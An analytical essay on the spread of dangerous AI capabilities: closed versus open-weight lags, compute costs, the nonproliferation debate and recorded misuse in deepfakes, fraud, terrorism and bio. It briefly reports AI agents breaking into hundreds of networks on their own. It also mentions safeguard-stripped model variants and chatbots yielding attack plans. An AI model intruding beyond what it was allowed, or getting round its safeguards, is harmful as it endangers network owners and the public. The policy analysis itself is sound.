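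Even a small change in the threshold can change the lag between closed and open-weight models by months, because the lag depends on when a few models were released. On Epoch's index, the closed model GPT-5 reached 150 points in August 2025. The open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in early April 2026, and K2.6, also open-weight, passed 150 two weeks later, so the lag was more than eight months. K2.6 also passed 151 points, a level no closed model had passed until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the lag at 151 was only five months. One point is much less than the uncertainty in these scores (the interval for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159), so neither lag is a reliable estimate.

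An average also leaves out lags that haven't ended. Suppose open-weight models have matched four closed results, after 3, 4, 5 and 8 months, and have still not matched a fifth after 15 months. The average of the completed lags is five months, but the fifth lag is already three times that long. In July 2026, K3 still had not matched closed models' ability to run chosen code in ExploitBench. Studies that start with an open-weight model and look for its closed equivalent miss the abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

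By the end of 2026, closed models had solved a harder network, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers only OpenAI's models, and AISI planned to test other developers' models later. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers in September, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight model with similar skill between January and April 2027. That range is reasonable for planning but is a poor prediction. Zero Energy has no planted route to the target, so a model has to discover one, and that ability may take longer to reproduce. An open-weight model with similar skill could also arrive sooner, as K3 did.

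### Cheaper training and more developers

The lag before a dangerous capability becomes widely available ends partly because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes two results of cheaper training, an access effect and a performance effect. The following invented example assumes that capability depends only on spending and efficiency, and that better chips and methods together cut the cost of reaching any given level of capability tenfold every two years.

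| Year | Cost of reaching the threshold | Developers who can afford it | What $1 billion buys, as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | $100 million | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | $10 million | 300 | 100 |
| 6 | $1 million | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The access effect raises the number of developers from three to 3,000. The performance effect gives a developer that still spends $1 billion a thousand times the computing it would need for the threshold, after allowing for better methods. (A thousand times the computing would not make the model a thousand times as good at anything in particular.)

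If the leading developer tripled its spending, it would get further ahead, but a developer with $10 million would still reach the threshold in year 4. The gap in score can therefore grow without changing when the capability becomes common.

The waits in the table are the longest one would expect, because they assume that nobody publishes anything. If one of the 30 developers in year 2 releases its weights, everyone else needs only enough hardware to run the model, not enough to train one. A group with $50,000 might have had to wait until well after year 6 to train its own model, but it could run the released one in year 2.

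### When more people want it

Sytsma (2026) also considers demand in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research institute RAND. In his model, each actor compares the value of a capability to itself with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth getting, including some that a government wants to exclude. The gap between the number of actors who want the capability and the number the government will tolerate keeps growing. Enforcement therefore takes more work, and controls can weaken even if the policy stays the same.

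Export controls and limits on cloud access raise the cost of acquiring a capability. With the falling costs in the table above, the delay from a control that multiplies the cost by *k* is

delay = 2 years × log₁₀(*k*)

A control that doubles the cost of acquiring a capability delays its spread by about seven months, and one that raises the cost tenfold delays it by two years. These delays apply only to actors who would pay the original cost but not the higher one. If the cost rises from $10 million to $20 million, a criminal group that values the capability at $15 million will wait. A group that values it at $5 million would not have bought it at either price, and a state that values it at $1 billion will still buy it.

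Sytsma finds that a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. A regime can last longer if its enforcement costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. If monitoring one developer costs $1 million a year, monitoring every developer in the table would cost $3 million in year 0 and $3 billion in year 6. The cost of screening orders at DNA synthesis companies would rise much less, because the number of companies need not grow with the number of people who have a model.

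He therefore recommends using the time gained to protect the other inputs needed to cause harm, since these may stay scarce after the models become widely available. This is good advice for biology, where materials and laboratories are real obstacles. It is less useful for computer attacks, where an attacker may need few inputs besides the model, and where the time is best spent fixing the systems that could be attacked.

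The framework is deliberately simple. Most of the 3,000 developers in the example would want the model for ordinary business, so demand for a capability is not the same as intent to misuse it. Growing demand makes enforcement harder mainly because a malicious buyer can hide among more legitimate ones.

### Stop the spread or use the time

Governments could respond to a short lag by trying to make it permanent or by preparing for its end. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, breaks the argument for the first response into five steps:

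1. AI is getting much better at programming and scientific research.
2. At some point this could make it much easier to attack vital infrastructure or release a new biological weapon.
3. There are enough malicious people that some will try.
4. Society can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions.
5. Only a strict effort to prevent the spread of such models can manage the risk.

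Toner accepts the first four and rejects the fifth, but the evidence for the first four is uneven. The results on AISI's simulated networks strongly support the first and also support the second for computer attacks. The second is less certain for biology, where the Massachusetts laboratory trial found no clear benefit for beginners. Aum Shinrikyo is an example of the third, but such groups have been rare. The fourth depends on the type of harm, because a company can usually restore its computers after an attack, but nobody can undo the release of a disease that spreads easily.

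The fifth step has the support of AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue for a nonproliferation regime with three parts. Governments would track advanced chips to restrict their spread. Developers would secure the weights of models that people could misuse, and build in safeguards that make a model less likely to help with an attack. According to Toner, they want to keep dangerous models from malicious people indefinitely, and they deal with rivalry between great powers separately.

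Toner's objection depends on whether the target is the frontier or a fixed level of capability. A frontier target covers only the most advanced systems at any time, which need enormous clusters of chips that governments can find. A fixed-capability target covers every system above a certain level, such as the ability to help a beginner attack a power grid. The number of such systems keeps growing as costs fall. Toner writes that work that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

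She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Over time, the inspections would intrude on more people and work less well. She thinks limits on chip exports make sense for slowing rivals at the frontier, but not for stopping somebody from putting eight chips in a basement.

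Her alternative is to treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which everyone knows what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, prepare vaccines and help infrastructure companies improve their security. Delaying the wide release of a capability would lengthen the buffer, so she supports limited nonproliferation. Noticing earlier that the capability is coming would also lengthen it. If a test gives six months' warning before a closed model crosses a threshold and the lag is five months, defenders have eleven months instead of five.

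Supporters of strict controls can best reply that eleven months is too little time to prepare defences. Replacing a power grid's control systems can take many years, as can developing a vaccine against an unknown disease, and some harms may never have a good defence. A strict regime that works for only five years could still be worthwhile if it covers the most dangerous period, and even one that eventually fails would provide more time than a voluntary delay. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, that a new technique could suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking, and that she is pessimistic about our chances if AI advances very quickly.

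Her best reply is that a short lag hurts nonproliferation at least as much. If rivals can match a closed model in four months, a government has four months to set up controls covering every developer in the world, including those in countries that refuse to take part. A single release of weights would make those controls ineffective for that capability, while a hospital that has improved its security keeps the benefit whoever releases a model next. Later evidence supports her on this point. Moonshot released K3's weights eleven days after the model went on sale, and no American control on closed models could have prevented the release.

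Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from malicious people "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer by tightening security across government and business, instead of concentrating on safeguards and export bans for the best closed models. He is probably right that nobody can keep a fixed level of ability scarce forever. But K3 still needs a small cluster of expensive chips, so the desktop model he describes may be years away, and that delay would give people time to replace old equipment.

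Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two and better protection against theft. She supports delay too, but disagrees with them about what to do when it ends. A government that expects to keep a capability contained has less reason to pay for defences against it, and will be badly exposed if an open-weight model has that capability sooner than expected. Preparation can also fail, because people have to act on the warning, and many of WannaCry's victims had not.

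## What recorded misuse shows

By late 2026, there was enough evidence of common harms, such as fake sexual images and fraud, to compare with each measure's predictions, but almost no evidence of rare harms, especially biological attacks. Most of the evidence comes from people who looked for it, and they can detect some kinds of misuse much better than others.

### Sexual deepfakes

For fake sexual images of real people, the two measures should give nearly the same count. Once an image model is good enough, its user needs little more than photographs of the victim, so almost everyone who has the model is a capable holder. Abuse should be rare until models reach that quality and then grow as more people get them.

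*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, mostly on the sharing site Civitai. These are image generators that people have adapted to depict particular individuals. Users had downloaded them just under 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. The study attributes their spread to sharing sites and to high-quality open models, such as Flux, that are easy to adapt.

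The number of variants is a poor measure of the number of victims. A single variant can produce any number of images, and people who intend abuse may never upload their variants to a public site.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, provides better yearly figures, though they cover only children. The growth rate varies widely depending on what the charity counts. The figures below come from the charity's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) and Fortune's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM*. The 2024 total for images and videos is calculated from the reported 14% increase.

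| AI-generated material found | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Videos alone | 13 | 3,443 | About 265 times as many |

If the charity counted images and videos in the same way, the number of still images fell by about a third while the number of videos rose sharply.

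The videos are the clearest sign of a threshold. The charity found 1,286 of them in the first half of 2025, when it called such videos "indistinguishable" from real footage, according to The Independent's *AI-generated child sex abuse videos ‘now as lifelike as real footage’*. It found another 2,157 in the second half. The jump from 13 in a year to more than a thousand in six months is much easier to explain if video models had just become good enough than if copies had gradually accumulated.

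It is less clear whether abuse then grew with the number of variants. The Oxford study gives a running total of variants but no matching count of victims, so it can't show whether abuse rose in proportion. The apparent fall in still images suggests it didn't, since image models had passed the threshold earlier and their variants remained easy to get. But analysts can count only what they find, and one large collection could change a year's total.

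More recent figures show that abuse is still growing. In October 2026 the charity reported finding more AI-generated abuse images between January and June than in the whole of 2025. A British helpline received 420 reports from children of fake sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. That is about twice the previous rate, although some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. Others may come from "nudification" services, whose customers can produce abusive images without having a copy of any model. Once the tools produce good enough images, the number of people using them is therefore a better guide to abuse than the number of model variants.

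### Fraud and computer intrusion

In September 2026, RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* concluded that most documented criminal activity had involved closed models. People have downloaded open-weight language models billions of times, so a count of open copies appears to be a poor guide to which models criminals mostly use.

RUSI draws on the companies' own reports. In May 2026 Google described criminals preparing to attack many targets through a previously unknown software flaw, using an exploit that AI had very probably helped them develop. In June Anthropic reported growing use of its models to write malware, steal passwords and copy data out of victims' systems. In July OpenAI said it had disrupted a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to carry out investment and romance scams and to impersonate the police.

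A simple capability threshold doesn't explain this pattern either. It may explain the exploit, because finding an unknown flaw is difficult and the best closed models are better at it. But a romance scam needs fluent, friendly messages, which free models could write long before 2026. The Cambodian network could have used a free model and avoided OpenAI's monitoring.

Convenience is probably a large part of the explanation. A closed service works immediately and in many languages. OpenAI's roughly one billion users don't have to choose a model, rent chips or fix a broken installation. For a gang that already knows how to defraud people, this convenience may matter more than privacy, at least until the company bans its accounts. If so, the amount of fraud should depend on how many runs criminals can easily get from any source, as the formula for bulk fraud implies.

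AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of company and government networks in the United States and Australia in 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). No criminal directed these intrusions, and they did not require any of the companies to lose or publish a copy of a model. The four companies would also add little to a count of holders. The number of running instances and how well the companies controlled them mattered more than the number of copies or holders.

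### What only a closed provider can see

Closed models may account for most recorded misuse partly because their providers keep logs. OpenAI can read a scammer's conversations, link several accounts and publish a report, but nobody receives a log when the same scammer runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

Documented cases can be a misleading guide to which models criminals use. Suppose 1,000 criminals use closed models and 1,000 use open ones, and investigators document 20% of the first group but only 1% of the second. The record would contain 200 closed-model cases and 10 open-model cases, so closed models would account for 95% of it. If the number of criminals using open models rose to 5,000, closed models would still account for 80%. They would remain the majority until 20,000 criminals used open models, 20 times as many as used closed ones.

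RUSI's finding shows that keeping the weights private is not enough to make a closed model safe. It can't establish whether criminals use closed or open models more, because nobody knows the real detection rates.

Evidence that doesn't depend on company logs is more useful here. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, describes interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said the group had been using major frontier systems since 2023. The interviewees had no obvious reason to name famous services if the group had used obscure open models, although people do remember famous names more easily. The interviews suggest that the preference for closed models is at least partly real, but they cover only one group and don't show whether fraudsters share that preference.

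Seized computers, court records and surveys of victims would also help researchers measure misuse. RUSI wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals routinely use the models in serious crime. That would help the police and could give researchers a record of misuse that doesn't come mainly from the companies selling closed models.

### Terrorists with ordinary weapons

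Boko Haram was killing people before it had AI. Juelich reports that former members said they had used AI to handle captured weapons, make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and avoid detection. One former commander told her that trial and error can kill you, whereas AI gives you accuracy.

If their accounts are right, neither measure captures much of the harm. The group was a capable holder of conventional weapons in 2022 and remained one in 2026, so the holder count did not change. It used commercial services, so it added no copies. The group did become more effective at fighting. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts this kind of effect, which it calls "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

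The British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of cases in which AI gave operational help with an attack or a plot. According to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, it lists more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 tools and associated with more than 70 deaths. An attacker who consulted a chatbot might have killed just as many people without it, and the total does not separate such deaths from any that AI made possible.

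The number of models without safeguards has grown much faster than the evidence of terrorists using them. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. According to ENTER.CO, a version without refusals now appears on average within three days of an open model's release, down from more than 24 days in 2024. But Tech Against Terrorism's report found no evidence, apart from one extremist chatbot, that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it covered.

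This early result weighs against a simple copy count, though investigators would miss private use of such models. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. The second point weakens the first, because chatbots increasingly fit that description.

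### Biological and chemical weapons

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News. The disclosure shows that a provider saw enough to be worried, but it does not establish that anyone was trying to make a weapon or came close, because much of the same knowledge is also used in medicine and basic research. If those users had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider might have been able to see the activity and report it.

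Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of a possible first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, told the Harvard Gazette in October 2026 that there had been no major biological or chemical incident so far. He also mentioned an attack in India in which, he said, models had been consulted about harmful substances such as ricin. So there is evidence that people have tried to get help from AI, but no known mass-casualty biological or chemical attack that investigators attribute to it.

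Counting capable holders predicts the small number of recorded cases if very few people can overcome the practical barriers, as the trial with beginners in Massachusetts suggested for mid-2025 models. Counting copies predicts more attempts as models spread, but failed attempts may never become public.

The older history suggests that a lack of ability, more than a lack of interest, has kept terrorists from causing mass deaths with chemical or nuclear weapons. In November 2001, Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had such weapons as a deterrent, and in 2003 a militant Saudi cleric gave religious approval to using them against American civilians. Yet terrorists after 2001 experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality (Bergen, 2026, *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*).

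Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. He finds these warnings more credible than those before the Iraq war because they come from the AI industry's leaders, not from politicians. This is a weak reason to believe them, since those leaders also benefit when people think their products are powerful.

### How many quiet years would be enough

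If an attack has a constant yearly chance *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ruling out a given *p* with the usual 95% confidence requires enough years without an attack for this chance to fall to 5% or less.

| Yearly risk to rule out | Attack-free years needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

No major AI-enabled biological attack has occurred in the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. That rules out a constant yearly risk above about 53%, but hardly anyone had proposed a risk that high. The record is too short to show whether AI has doubled the yearly risk from 1% to 2%, because the chance of four years without an attack would be 96% at the lower risk and 92% at the higher one.

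Even this calculation is too generous, because the risk has not been constant. The models of 2022 were far weaker than those of 2026, so a quiet 2023 is very weak evidence of what somebody could do with Mythos 5. The relevant quiet period for the newest models is only months long.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They propose systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios so that analysts can assign probabilities to them. This is sensible for an event that has never happened, but a detailed story can make an unlikely event feel likely. Each scenario therefore needs to specify which barriers an attacker would have to overcome, so that experiments can test them.

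### The record beside the predictions

The predictions in this table are what each measure would imply if it were the main guide to the harm.

| Harm | Main limit | Prediction from copies | Prediction from capable holders | Record to late 2026 | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Image quality, then the number of users | Abuse grows with downloads | Abuse jumps when quality is good enough | AI abuse videos found rose from 13 to 3,443 in a year | Fair for children, but depends on what analysts find |
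| Fraud | Volume | Criminals mostly use widely copied open models | Little change, since scammers were already capable | Most documented criminal use involves closed models | Poor; providers see only their own customers |
| Computer intrusion | Skill and unfixed flaws | Attacks rise as open copies spread | Attacks rise when models bring new people over the threshold | Criminals use AI for malware and exploits; the number of new attackers is unknown | Poor, for the same reason |
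| Conventional terrorism | Organisation, weapons and secrecy | Groups turn to uncensored open models | Little change, since established groups can already kill | More than 30 cases of operational help; Boko Haram used major frontier systems | Poor; a small tracker and interviews |
| Biological and chemical attack | Laboratory skill, equipment and materials | More attempts as models spread | Few or no attacks until more people clear the barriers | Suspicious use, but no major attack | Good for a large attack, very poor for failed attempts |

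The threshold has the best support where harm rose suddenly after quality suddenly improved, as happened with abusive videos. The holder count also correctly predicts that a biological attack would be rare, but almost any theory would predict that, so it is weak evidence for the measure. Both measures fit fraud worst, because the number of attempts matters there and neither measure counts attempts.

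### Predicting the first major attack

Harvard's Belfer Center published Casper's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* in October 2026. The study ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. Making them beforehand is valuable because after an attack, almost any theory can seem to have predicted it. Casper defines a major event as terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

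Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He thinks a developer that combines training, filters and user monitoring can make a closed model very secure against consistent misuse. If he is right, the spread of access matters more than the number of stored copies, because a badly guarded service can be as useful to an attacker as a download. Customers of a well-guarded service would not all count as capable holders, even if the model passed every capability test.

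The distinction between good and poor safeguards may be less clear in practice. Juelich, who also co-wrote the Belfer study, reports that the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A first attack through one of these services could still fit Casper's forecast if people decided afterwards that the service's safeguards had been poor. The forecast would be a fair test only if somebody rated the safeguards before the attack.

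His forecast about timing could better distinguish the two measures. He expects an open-weight model to match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, followed by a period of disruption. If crossing a threshold matters more, serious intrusions should rise soon after such a release, especially among attackers who could not manage them before. If the number of copies matters more, intrusions should rise gradually as downloads accumulate. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in November suggest that this test may already have begun.

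Casper also said that "something's eventually going to happen", which no period without incidents could disprove. Even a major attack would help to choose between the measures only if investigators established which model the attackers used, when they got it and what they could already do without it. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on a private computer, the only evidence may be on that computer.
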